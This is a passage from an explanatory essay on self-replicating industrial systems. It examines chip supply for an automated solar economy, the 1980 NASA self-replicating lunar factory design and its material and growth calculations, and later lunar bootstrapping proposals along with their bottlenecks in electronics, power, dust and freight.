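The older node needs 2.7 times as many wafers in total. If the loop could use all the wafer capacity that ASML expects the world to add in a year, it could make the equivalent of about 15 gigawatts of Rubin chips annually, compared with 40 using the newest node. The older node would avoid the 1.1 million EUV passes that the 3-nanometre wafers need, leaving about 0.9 million, mostly for memory. Each EUV machine could therefore support a little over twice as much computing. To do without EUV, the loop would have to use older memory as well.

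The extra electricity that older chips might need is less of a problem. Binder's automated worker uses about 92 watts for computing, which requires 2.3 square metres of solar film. If older chips needed five times the power, each worker's computing would require 11.5 square metres of film, about the size of a parking space. That could be acceptable where there is plenty of desert land.

This calculation may overstate the penalty for using an older node, because Nvidia designed the A100 for a style of arithmetic that AI now uses less, and a new 7-nanometre design could do better. But it also leaves out the slowdown from spreading a model across more chips. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second, between neighbouring chips at about one, and between racks at about a tenth of one. Patel cites a case in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran AI models about 20 times as fast as the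 previous generation, though their raw calculating speed was only two or three times as high. Both generations use much the same manufacturing process, so the example shows how much communication matters but does not measure the penalty for using an older node.

The machines for older chips are also easier to get. ASML (2026) expected to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV output. Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and wafer to sharpen the image. ASML sold 449 new and used lithography machines of all kinds in 2023 and 327 in 2025, which suggests it could make more of the older ones if customers wanted them. Canon and Nikon also make DUV machines. A loop would still need very high-quality lenses, but it would have more than one design to copy and far more experience to draw on.

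### Using fewer chips, or buying them

More efficient AI is the fastest remedy, because new software can run on existing processors and doesn't require a new fab. If chip production grew by 30% a year, the computing needed for each worker would have to fall by 35% a year for the automated workforce to keep doubling annually. Binder expects costs to fall quickly, and a few years of such progress could sustain the loop's growth during the slow start of a fab-building programme. This progress could not continue indefinitely, because every task requires some minimum amount of computing.

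Much of the loop doesn't need advanced chips. The controller in a solar inverter or the sensor in a robot's elbow can use chip designs that are decades old. ASML's PAS 5500, a lithography machine from the early 1990s, is still widely used, and ASML estimates that machines of this kind make around two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones. Such a machine would be far easier to reproduce than an EUV machine. Ellery goes further and proposes printing simple electronics for a lunar factory instead of building a fab. These circuits could control motors and furnaces, but they could not run the AI that Musk's loop relies on to direct the work.

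That leaves the option of closing the rest of the loop and buying the AI processors, which are light and can serve many robots from the same data centre. At first, the loop could get more chips by outbidding phone and computer makers, but Patel thinks little of this capacity is left, because AI already has most of what fabs could switch over. Once the loop had taken over the other buyers' share and run short of efficiency gains, it could grow only as fast as the chip supply. If that supply grew by 30% a year, the loop would double every 2.6 years.

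That would still be far faster than any large economy grows today. But suppliers could stop selling to the loop, even if it built its own fabs and bought only the machines. ASML already needs a government licence to export an EUV system, so refusing the licence could stop the loop from adding leading-edge capacity, even while its existing machines kept running.

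## The 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating lunar factory

Every part that a lunar factory can't make has to arrive by rocket, so there is much more reason than on Earth to make everything on site, including chips. A small NASA team designed such a factory in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists the factory's elements and gives the team's estimates of the mass and power of each group of machines. The design was more detailed than Lackner and Wendt's work on desert robots fifteen years later.

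### How the team came about

NASA ran the study jointly with the American Society for Engineering Education. Freitas and Merkle report that 65 scientists, engineers, professors and NASA staff met for ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara in California, at a cost of under $1 million. The organisers had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines because the topic was controversial. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, had told an audience in San Francisco the year before that 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. He visited in the third week and insisted that somebody take on the topic. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) formed their own team, which had at most two months to produce the design.

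The team asked which functions a factory must perform to copy itself, and whether lunar soil and known industrial processes could support all of them. It produced two designs. In von Tiesenhausen's, each factory builds separate copies of itself and may need gigawatts of power. Freitas's design, which the team worked out in much more detail, is a single disc that grows outward from a 100-tonne seed and starts with 1.7 megawatts.

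### The 100-tonne seed

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and partly because some of the chemical equipment would not work well on a smaller scale. Frosch had also been using the figure in public.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Solar canopy | 22.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
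| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons | 1.0 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse and transport | 2.1–3.2 |
| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** |

Because the target of 100 tonnes falls inside this range, the team considered the design's feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated". The team sized the equipment to produce 100 tonnes of machinery a year. At that rate, a 63-tonne factory could copy itself in under eight months of operation, while a 146-tonne one would need nearly 18 months.

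Five paving robots, the heaviest in the seed, make the factory floor. Each carries a pair of curved mirrors 5.4 metres across, which focus sunlight on levelled soil until it melts at about 1,300°C. The melt sets into basalt slabs a metre square and three centimetres thick. The robots take a year to pave a disc 120 metres across.

The solar canopy hangs over the whole disc on a light frame, three or four metres up. Its mass of 22 tonnes works out to about 2 kilograms per square metre, a sixth of the figure for a standard panel on Earth, which is plausible without wind or hail. If the cells were 15% efficient, as the team assumed for its other design, the canopy would supply about 2.4 megawatts with the sun overhead. That is enough for the factory's nominal 1.7 megawatts, but the top of the team's range, 11.5 megawatts, would take a canopy about five times the size of the factory floor. Nearly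 all of that uncertainty comes from the chemical plant. The team expected the plant's power use to be near the low end, because the chosen process works in solution at low temperatures.

Computer vision was so poor in 1980 that the team largely avoided relying on it. The robots would instead find their position to within a centimetre from a grid of radio beacons. The mining robots would still need cameras, because a map wouldn't show a boulder that had recently rolled into the pit. The team admitted that the necessary software was beyond the state of the art. If nobody managed to develop it, people on Earth could control the factory remotely. The factory would then lack information closure, but it could still make all its own machinery.

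### One load of regolith

Production starts with the seed's two mining robots, which are modified front-end loaders weighing 2.2 tonnes each. Every eight hours, each robot makes a round trip of about 40 kilometres and brings back 1.8 tonnes of regolith, which it tips into a hopper at the edge of the factory.

Magnets first pull out the grains of metallic iron, which make up about 0.5% of the soil. The plant can then separate the minerals by suspending the powder in a liquid whose acidity leaves one mineral without an electric charge. A voltage across the tank moves all the others away.

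Hydrofluoric acid then breaks down the minerals. The silicon leaves as a gas, and the metals stay behind as fluorine compounds, which the plant separates. The plant reacts the aluminium compound with sodium, which takes the fluorine and leaves aluminium metal. Further steps recover the acid and the sodium for the next batch.

A solar furnace melts the aluminium for casting. The casting robot has about a thousand patterns, one for each kind of small or medium-sized part. It uses these to shape moulds in wet plaster, or carves the mould if it has no pattern for the part. It makes the moulds in a chamber of nitrogen because the water in the plaster would boil away in a vacuum. Once the metal has set, the robot breaks the mould and recycles the plaster. The team expected about a tenth of the parts to need further cutting or smoothing with a carbon dioxide laser.

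Finished parts go to a warehouse. Fixed robots assemble them into machines, and mobile robots carry the machines to the rim of the disc and install them. The mining robots haul the waste back to the pit.

The team planned to process 40 kilograms of regolith for each kilogram of new factory, so one load of regolith yields about 46 kilograms of parts. Parts weigh 100 grams on average, so a new factory needs about a million of them. The casting robot would have to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds for a year. The team thought this feasible because most of the parts would be simple.

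### Balancing the elements

To test whether lunar soil could supply the factory, the team calculated an extraction ratio for each element. This is the mass of regolith the plant must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of factory:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

Here $O_n$ is the share of element $n$ in the factory's mass, $I_n$ is its share in the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team put at 93% for every element. The plant can extract many elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much it has to dig. If the factory processes only $R$ kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, its closure by mass is

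$$C = \sum_n O_n \min\!\left(1, \frac{R}{R_n}\right)$$

Bulk metals are easy to supply. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so even a factory made entirely of aluminium would need only 16 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Hydrogen is much harder to supply. The factory needs only about 200 kilograms of it for every 100 tonnes of machinery, but the soil contains 55 parts per million, so supplying it takes about 39 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery.

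The team compared three lists of ingredients.

| Mix of elements | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average non-fuel minerals people consume | 28 | 1,631 |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, the factory could supply more than 90% of its own mass with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, and almost all the digging would be for the last few percent. A lunar factory built from the American mix would need about 75 times as much soil as the team planned for, and its mining robots alone would weigh over 300 tonnes.

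The team therefore designed the factory to avoid rare elements. It uses 18 elements, including iron, aluminium, silicon, titanium and carbon, but no copper or rare-earth metals. Its motors would therefore need aluminium windings and weaker magnets, making them bulkier than ordinary ones. The plan also falls slightly short of its target of full closure, which requires 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, because it allows for only 40.

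Hydrogen has the least margin in the budget. Water, mostly for plaster, takes 39% of the 200 kilograms a year, and ammonia takes 27%. Acids and other chemicals take most of the rest, leaving 5%, or 10 kilograms, for leaks. That is very little for a chemical plant in a vacuum, and the team acknowledged that one major leak could seriously jeopardise the factory. It suggested digging where the soil contains more hydrogen, expanding the factory more slowly, or importing small amounts of hydrogen.

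The method is sound and more informative than just saying that the Moon has plenty of metal. Its weak point is $O_n$, because nobody had a full inventory of the factory and the team had to estimate how much of each element the machines contain. If the machines needed a few kilograms of an element missing from the list, such as tungsten for furnace parts, the ratio of 45 could rise sharply.

### Can it make every part?

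A factory with the right elements may still be unable to shape them into every part it needs. A proper test would start from a complete parts list for the seed. The team estimated that drawing up and checching such a list would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for the simplest system, compared with about 10,000 hours for the entire summer study.

The team considered 24 common kinds of machine part, from bolts and shafts to springs and hoses, and argued that a factory able to make all of them could probably make most machines. The factory would use four processes: plaster casting, laser machining, depositing metal vapour to form thin sheets, and extruding basalt into fibres for insulation.

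This argument leaves out a lot. The 24 kinds include gaskets, seals and hoses, which factories on Earth usually make from rubber or plastic, but the chemical plant's list of products includes neither material. Precision is a bigger problem. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, and the laser to about a hundredth of a millimetre per centimetre, but the gearboxes in a robot's joints need tolerances of a few micrometres. A robot built to the factory's tolerances would have looser joints than the robot that built it, and might then make even looser parts for the next one.

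A paper design is good at catching failures that can be calculated, such as a plant running out of hydrogen or having too little solar power for its furnaces. Wear, dust, blocked pipes and accumulating error are harder to catch this way because they depend on how machines behave after months of use, and nobody had run any of these machines on the Moon.

The team's goal for the baseline design was to make everything on site, so there is no list of imported parts. But the team thought that 90–95% closure might be more economical, and suggested that items such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments could come from Earth.

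### The chip unit

The seed is supposed to include a unit for making chips, the part of the factory most likely to prevent closure, but the evidence for its size is very thin. Its mass of 7,000 kilograms and power draw of "perhaps 20 kW" are supported only by a personal communication from someone named Meylink. The table of masses instead lists 3,000 kilograms for electronics, in brackets, and the lower total of 63 tonnes leaves out even that.

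Today a large advanced fab draws around 100 megawatts, or 5,000 times as much as the lunar chip unit. The comparison is a little unfair, since such a fab serves customers worldwide and the lunar unit only has to equip one new factory a year. Even that would have taken a lot of chips by 1980 standards. The team estimated that the factory's computers would need about 15.5 billion bits of memory. The most advanced memory chips then coming onto the market held about 64,000 bits, so each new factory would need about 240,000 of them. The unit would have to make a working memory chip about every two minutes, in addition to processors and sensors.

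It is also unclear how the unit would print its circuits. The chemical plant would make acids and gases for chipmaking, but the team's list of chemicals does not include photoresist, even though the team knew of no significant omission. William Zachary, who studied lunar chipmaking in a separate paper, thought the process might not need wet chemistry in space. The team may therefore have had another way of patterning wafers in mind.

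The chip-making unit would be harder to build today than in 1980, because the machines that make the best chips have become far more complex. It is also less necessary, because one memory chip can now hold 16 billion bits, enough to replace all 240,000 memory chips in the 1980 design. A few kilograms of modern chips from Earth would probably be enough to run the whole factory, but it would stop growing if the shipments stopped.

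### The growth schedule

The team assumed the factory would copy itself in a year and sized the mining robots and chemical plant to meet that target, so the one-year figure is not a finding of the study. An earlier design by Freitas, which would have extracted all 84 industrial elements from asteroid material, had a replication time of 500 years.

It is also a working year, which the schedule counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop during the two-week lunar night. The first working year goes on unpacking and paving. After that the team gave two versions of the schedule. In the slower one, each factory builds its own copy and the number doubles every working year. In the faster one, all the factories work together on the next one. If one factory takes a year to build another, $N$ factories take $1/N$ of a year, so the time to reach $N$ factories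 is

$$T = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

| Calendar years | Working years | Factories (each copies itself) | Output (tonnes a year) | Factories (all work together) | Output (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| 10 | 5 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1.2 million |
| 36 | 18 | 131,072 | 13 million | 37 million | 3.7 billion |

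The study's best-known figure, an output of a million tonnes a year after ten years, comes from the faster version and counts working years. Those ten working years take 20 calendar years, by which time the slower version produces only a twenty-fourth as much. Even the faster version reaches barely a seventh of the 9 million tonnes of aluminium a year that Frosch had mentioned for the same period.

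The faster schedule corresponds to a growth rate of 1 per working year, or 0.5 per calendar year, and a doubling time of about 17 months. Binder's estimate for an all-solar economy on Earth is also 17 months, but this is a coincidence, because the lunar figure follows from a replication time that the team simply chose. The faster schedule requires every machine to start helping to build others as soon as it is finished. By the tenth working year, the factories would have to complete a new factory every 42 minutes. If half a working year passed between making a factory's parts and its first output, the growth rate would fall from 1 to 0.70 per working year, and the faster schedule would almost match the slower one. The slower schedule is therefore the better guide to what the design could do, if it worked at all.

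Neither version accounts for imports from Earth. If 5–10% of each new factory came from Earth, output of 51,200 tonnes a year would require 2,600 to 5,100 tonnes of deliveries, or 26 to 51 landings a year, each as large as the one that delivered the original seed.

### What happened to the plan

The team urged NASA to start at once with something much simpler. A robot connected to a computer would assemble a second robot from ready-made sections, load a copy of its own software and switch the new robot on. The second robot would then have to build a third to prove that it had inherited the ability to do so. The team called this the fertility test. Freitas and Gilbreath put the cost at $5–50 million and the time at about five years. This would still be difficult, because robot arms were then weak for their weight and people assembled them by hand from parts that suited human fingers. Later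 stages would add machines that make the parts, and the team wanted a lunar factory to begin operating early in the twenty-first century.

The timetable seemed less ambitious then than it does now. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design at a conference the next spring, considered a replicating system credible if a dedicated programme could develop the technology within two decades. They pointed to a production line at the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, where three operators and a supervisor did the work of 30 people. They also cited a Japanese study of an unmanned factory, whose goals explicitly included self-reproduction. These examples were good reasons to expect more automated machining, but they had little bearing on whether a factory could make its own machine tools, let alone its own chips.

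NASA did not fund the plan. Frosch left when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to pursue it. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for a further study of replication and closure, but apparently nothing came of it. Charles Rosen, a roboticist who had advised earlier studies of space manufacturing, tried to interest the National Science Foundation but failed. In 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he knew "of no one now working seriously on it". The design attracted wide press coverage, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with inspiring a Japanese lunar study, a master's thesis and at least one science fiction novel.

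The decision not to fund the factory is weak evidence about whether it could have worked. Freitas and Merkle attribute the decision to the change of leadership, probably encouraged by resistance within the agency, and mention no technical review that found a fatal flaw. Their assessment is not independent, since Freitas was on the team and edited its report. They emphasise that the design, unlike earlier ones, aimed for 100% closure, and write that it achieved this for materials. The 1982 report more cautiously describes closure as plausible, provided that no more than a twentieth of the hydrogen is lost.

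## Later plans for growing industry on the Moon

The 1980 team gave its lunar factory a chip-making unit but did not work out how it would make them. Later designers have postponed the problem, worked around it, or accepted that Earth will keep supplying chips and skilled supervision.

### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) suggest landing a small set of machines that could not build a copy of itself. Robots steered from Earth would use it to build cruder machines from impure metal, roughly at the level of 1700s technology. Those machines would build better ones, until lunar industry could make everything it needed.

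The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes, compared with 100 tonnes for the seed in the 1980 design. It consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station.

| Generation | What it adds | Electronics made on the Moon | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Imported machines that make gases, crude metal and solar cells | None | From Earth |
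| 2.0 and 2.5 | Crude machines, then plastics and rubber | A few simple components | From Earth |
| 3.0 | Larger chemical plants | 90%, but no chips | From Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | Lithography machines | 95% | AI under close supervision |
| 5.0 | Factories for chips and robots | 99% | AI under loose supervision |
| 6.0 | Exports to the asteroid belt | 100% | Almost autonomous |

Because machines made of weak metal must be heavier, Metzger and colleagues assume that second-generation equipment weighs 2.5 times as much as the imported originals, and third-generation equipment 1.5 times as much. If the printers run at full capacity and each generation takes two years, the plan requires 41 tonnes of deliveries and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 humanoid robots. At half capacity, it requires 12 tonnes delivered over about 20 years, but ends with only 156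 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots.

These low figures depend on reaching full closure. The first set includes about 390 kilograms of electronics, or 5% of its mass. At that share, 40,000 tonnes of machinery would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, about 50 times the mass of everything the plan delivers. Importing only the last 1% of the electronics would help only for a while, because Metzger and colleagues expect the finished industry to triple every year. The first year's growth would require 40 tonnes of imports, as much as the whole plan had needed up to then, and the fifth year's would require over 3,000 tonnes.

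Metzger and colleagues chose the percentages in the table as targets rather than deriving them from a list of what a chip plant needs. They do set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal for dust-free buildings. They also expect that robots will eventually build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That comparison gives little confidence, because ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers to make its lithography machines. The plan needs only basic machines and chips with fewer transistors than Earth's best, so it is more believable for motor controllers than for the processors that run AI.

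The timetable is also sensitive to ordinary production problems. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study of space settlement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) recalculates the output of the first set of machines. On the original assumptions, the machines would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. If the printers work at a fifth of the assumed speed, have solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output falls to 2.24 tonnes. Going by the masses in the plan, each second-generation set needs about 12 tonnes of printed parts, so the time to make one would rise from six months to more than five years.

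The slower printing speed is close to what commercial machines managed when Metzger and colleagues wrote. They propose printing moulds and casting most parts in them, much as the 1980 team planned. Reduced sunlight is harder to make up for. A drop in sunlight from 70% to 40% cuts each generation's output to 57% of what it would have been. The loss compounds, so after five generations output is only 6% of what it would have been.

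### Designing the chip out

Ellery considers a chip fab infeasible inside a self-replicating system and has spent years working on machines that could do without a fab. The work starts with the electric motor. Printers, lathes, pumps, drills and rovers all consist largely of motors and their control circuits, so Ellery argues that a factory able to print both could make almost any machine.

Iron would be the main material. Heating ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium, with hydrogen at 900°C produces iron, titanium oxide and water, and splitting the water recovers the hydrogen. A tonne of soil containing 10% ilmenite would yield at most 37 kilograms of iron. Lunar soil has too little neodymium and samarium for strong permanent magnets, so the motors would use electromagnets instead.

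For wiring, Ellery chose kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, which avoids the need to extract aluminium. But kovar has nearly 30 times the electrical resistance of copper, so a motor wound with it would waste far more power as heat, and heat is hard to get rid of in a vacuum. Aluminium would be much better, and Ellery's university has since worked on extracting it.

Printing a motor was difficult. Its core needs thin layers of steel with insulation between them, because a changing magnetic field drives wasteful currents through solid steel. Ellery's group first printed the steel layers as one piece, but the struts that joined them gave those currents a path. The group then tried iron particles in plastic, which blocks the currents but carries the magnetic field less well. Flat printed coils also worked, but Ellery called their field "actually quite weak" in the press report *Self-Replicating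 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*.

*3D Printed Motor* describes several later working prototypes built on inexpensive commercial equipment, as part of an effort to print the core, windings, insulation and permanent magnets. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* mentions repeat tests of a fully printed motor. In *3D Printing Mechatronics Components for Reconfigurable Robotics*, Sankar and colleagues (2024) combined a printed motor with a simple control circuit and found the unit a viable prototype. These results show that a printer can make a motor that turns. They are weaker evidence that one could be made on the Moon, because Sankar and colleagues used standard and modified plastic filaments, and Ellery had ruled out making strong permanent magnets there.

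The programme has moved more slowly than planned. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery estimated in 2017 that a working self-copying printer was six years away. Seven years later, the group was testing motor units. The same paper projects about a million machines on the Moon within six years of the first, but this assumes that each generation takes six months.

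For electronics, Ellery would replace transistors with vacuum tubes, in which a hot metal cathode gives off electrons. Tubes need only a few materials, such as glass, nickel, kovar and tungsten, and can run for a long time. One BBC transmitter tube ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years. But nickel, cobalt and tungsten are scarce in ordinary lunar soil. Ellery hopes to drill for them in the remains of iron asteroids buried under craters, but acknowledges that usable deposits may not be found near the surface.

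A conventional computer built from tubes would be enormous. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) instead proposes neural networks wired directly as circuits, each printed for one job. Ellery's group tested the idea with two artificial neurons, which steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. The group had not printed any electronics by 2017.

Running a factory takes far more than the two neurons that can steer a robot round a box. Suppose, generously, that one tube-based neuron did the work of a million digital operations a second and used one watt to keep its cathodes hot. Matching the quadrillion operations a second that Binder allows for each automated worker would then take a billion neurons and a gigawatt of power, compared with 92 watts for modern chips. Tubes could still hold a motor at a set speed or keep a furnace at the right temperature, but planning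 and problem-solving would have to be done by imported processors or from Earth by radio.

### Keeping people and imports in the loop

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes a lunar factory that people on Earth would run remotely and that would import its most complicated machinery. Shubov thinks a fully independent factory may be so difficult that only a civilisation spread across the solar system could build one.

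The paper gives no figure for the seed's mass or the doubling time, but it puts the colony at several million tonnes after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies a seed of roughly 1,000 tonnes or more. An ordinary 25-tonne machine for making steel pipe produces its own weight in pipe in two days, and Shubov estimates that a whole chain of about five machines would take 12 to 20 days to do the same. Shaping metal is therefore unlikely to be the slowest step. Power, smelting, assembly and imported parts are more likely to limit growth.

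Like imported chips, human guidance becomes a bottleneck. Turyshev calculates that if 100 robots each need half an hour of help a day, their operators must work a total of 50 hours a day. At that rate, the 100,000 robots in Metzger and colleagues' larger case would need 6,250 people on eight-hour shifts, and three times as many a year later. A signal also takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. Turyshev estimates that this delay limits remote control to motions slower than one cycle every 20 seconds, so a robot fitting a shaft into a bearing has to control its own grip.

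Turyshev also gives a growth condition that exposes a common mistake in plans of this kind. If each tonne of plant makes $u$ tonnes of suitable new plant a year, a share $\beta$ of this goes into expansion and replacement, and a fraction $\delta$ of the plant wears out, the growth rate is

$$g = \beta u - \delta$$

This looks only at the total. Every essential class of equipment $j$ must also satisfy

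$$Q_j + I_j \ge (\delta_j + g)\,K_j$$

where $K_j$ is the stock of that class, $Q_j$ is local production, $I_j$ is imports and $\delta_j$ is the fraction that wears out each year. The table applies this to a 1,000-tonne factory with invented numbers.

| Class | Stock (tonnes) | Wears out per year | New supply (tonnes a year) | Growth rate it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and heavy machinery | 900 | 5% | 600 | 0.62 |
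| Motors and actuators | 80 | 10% | 48 | 0.50 |
| Electronics | 20 | 20% | 5 | 0.05 |

The supply of electronics limits the factory's growth to 0.05 a year, a doubling time of 14 years. Total tonnage alone would imply growth of 0.60 a year and a doubling time of 14 months, because the factory adds 653 tonnes a year and loses 57. If the electronics supply stays at 5 tonnes a year, replacements will eventually use all of it, and growth will stop at 1,250 tonnes. Doubling steel output would not raise the growth rate or this limit.

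Partial closure can still be worthwhile. In one of Turyshev's examples, a plant makes 100 tonnes a year of something a settlement would otherwise import. The plant takes three years to reach full output, but over ten years it reduces deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, including the plant itself. It then still imports 16 tonnes a year of ingredients and support. That works well for a settlement of fixed size, but in an exponentially growing industry those imports would double each time the industry did.

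### Metal and solar cells from simulated soil

Most experiments use simulants, blends of Earth minerals that imitate lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues report that NASA teams and their partners tested oxygen plants on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea in 2008 and 2010. Another method passes an electric current through soil in a bath of molten salt, removing the oxygen and leaving metal. Turyshev cites tests at 950°C that produced oxygen and a mixture of metals from simulant, but nobody had settled how to turn the mixture into alloys with known properties. The mixture is close to the poor-quality metal that Metzger and colleagues expect their second generation to use.

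*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes using the same process to get silicon from anorthite, a common mineral in the lunar highlands. Carleton University, where Ellery works, lists two papers on extracting aluminium from regolith or simulant, at least one from 2024.

Designers disagree about whether a lunar factory could make solar cells. Metzger and colleagues include a 188-kilogram machine for making them in their first set of equipment. Ellery expected cells made from simple lunar silicon to convert only 1–5% of sunlight into electricity, and preferred to focus sunlight on vacuum tubes, which would convert about 10%. Shubov doubts that a young lunar base could deposit semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and would import bare cells and cover them with lunar glass. At the 1,700 watts per kilogram that Shubov quotes,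 cells for the 1.7-megawatt factory proposed in 1980 would weigh one tonne.

The rocket company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. Its reactor melts the material at about 1,600°C and passes a current through it, which separates iron, silicon and aluminium from oxygen. The company reported silicon more than 99.999% pure. This is good evidence that the chemistry works, and it weakens Shubov's objection. But at that purity, up to ten atoms in a million could be impurities, about 10,000 times too many for chips. People also made the cells in a laboratory, with equipment built on Earth.

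Paving has also had some success. Turyshev cites a test in which a laser melted simulant into interlocking slabs about 25 centimetres across. Ten samples had an average compressive strength of 94 megapascals, well above that of ordinary concrete. The standard deviation was 56 megapascals, so a builder would have to design for the weakest slabs.

The right chemistry depends on the site. According to *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026), ilmenite is relatively plentiful in the dark lava plains, called maria, but very scarce in the highland soil typical of the polar regions. Ellery's iron process therefore suits the maria, but the ice and the steadiest sunlight are at the poles. A polar factory would need something like Blue Origin's process, which processes the whole soil.

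### Night, dust and scarce elements

Away from the poles, night lasts about two weeks. Turyshev calculates that batteries to supply 10 megawatts for 336 hours would weigh 13,440 tonnes. By the same figures, the first set in Metzger and colleagues' plan, which draws 64 kilowatts, would need 86 tonnes of batteries, 11 times its own mass.

Ellery suggests storing energy in flywheels, which a factory could build from its own iron and motors. If plain iron flywheels stored 10 watt-hours per kilogram, keeping the same set running all night would take more than 2,000 tonnes of them, or nearly 90 years of the set's planned output. A small factory would do better to stop at night, or to operate at one of the few high polar sites where Metzger and colleagues expect enough sunlight to work 70% of the time.

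Lunar dust clings to surfaces. Turyshev estimates that the force holding a grain a thousandth of a millimetre in radius to a surface is over 100,000 times the grain's weight on the Moon, so it will not fall off a tilted panel. If dust cut a solar field's output by 20%, the factory would need 25% more panels. It would also need larger radiators, because dusty ones may shed heat less well. NASA has shown on lunar hardware that electric fields can remove dust, but has not yet shown that they can do so for years. Ellery's 2016 paper sets dust aside as a general lunar problem, which is fair for a first study of materials but leaves out a major cause of wear in motors and bearings.

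Hydrogen, the material in shortest supply in the 1980 budget, now looks much less scarce. Shubov cites estimates of 430 to 660 million tonnes of ice at the poles, and puts water at 2.5% of the upper soil in most of the craters that contain ice. Less than 80 tonnes of this soil would hold the 200 kilograms of hydrogen that the 1980 factory needed, compared with about 3,900 tonnes of ordinary soil. But the ice lies in cold, permanently dark craters, so the diggers would have to bring their own power. Turyshev warns that finding ice at one site does not prove that there is a usable reserve.

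The ice also contains carbon and nitrogen compounds, which Metzger and colleagues count on for plastics and rubber. Ellery assumes much less carbon, limits plastic to uses such as insulating wire, and replaces ordinary plastics with silicones, whose backbone is silicon and oxygen. A common silicone is about 32% carbon by mass, compared with 86% for polyethylene.

Making silicone requires chlorine, which is rare on the Moon. The factory would recycle its chlorine, but each doubling would need more to fill the new plants. Ellery would deliberately import this as salt, so that whoever controlled the salt could stop the machines from multiplying. The safeguard would work only as long as the machines could not extract the traces of chlorine in lunar minerals.

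### The Moon or a desert

The Moon's main advantage for a solar loop is sunlight. A panel that followed the Sun at the best polar sites could produce about six times as much energy in a year as one at the sunny site on Earth that Binder assumes. The vacuum is also useful for making tubes and working metal with electron beams.

A desert is better than the Moon in nearly every other way. A desert night lasts about 12 hours near the tropics, so a factory there needs a twenty-eighth of the energy storage required for a lunar night. It can take carbon and nitrogen from the air, pipe in water and cool its machines with fans. In the Moon's vacuum, heat can leave only by radiation. A 100-megawatt chip fab kept near room temperature would need about 24 hectares of radiating surface, even if that surface were shielded from the Sun and warm ground.

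Freight is the biggest difference between building on the Moon and building in a desert, where a lorry could deliver a replacement gearbox the next day. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole requires launching four kilograms into low Earth orbit. At $1,400 per kilogram, the price Shubov gives for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket in 2020, the launch alone would cost $840,000 for a 150-kilogram robot, 28 times the purchase price Binder assumes. Even at $100 per kilogram, the launch would cost twice as much as the robot.

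The first closed loop will break down often, in ways its designers did not foresee, so quick repairs and cheap spare parts matter more than extra sunlight. Turyshev would judge a settlement's independence partly by how long it keeps working after deliveries stop. Engineers could run that test in a desert by limiting a site to sunlight and local soil until a part fails that the site cannot replace.

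## What has been built so far

Nobody has run that test yet. But some machines already assemble copies of themselves, others print many of their own parts, and at least one factory makes robots for weeks with hardly anyone inside. Each performs one part of the loop and relies on outside sources for the rest.

### Machines that copy part of themselves

The 1980 NASA team wanted to start with a robot that assembled a second robot from ready-made sections. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later did roughly this on a small scale. *An Autonomous Self-Replicating Robotic System* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) describes a wheeled robot, built from Lego parts, that follows lines on the floor to the sections of another robot and joins them into a copy of itself.

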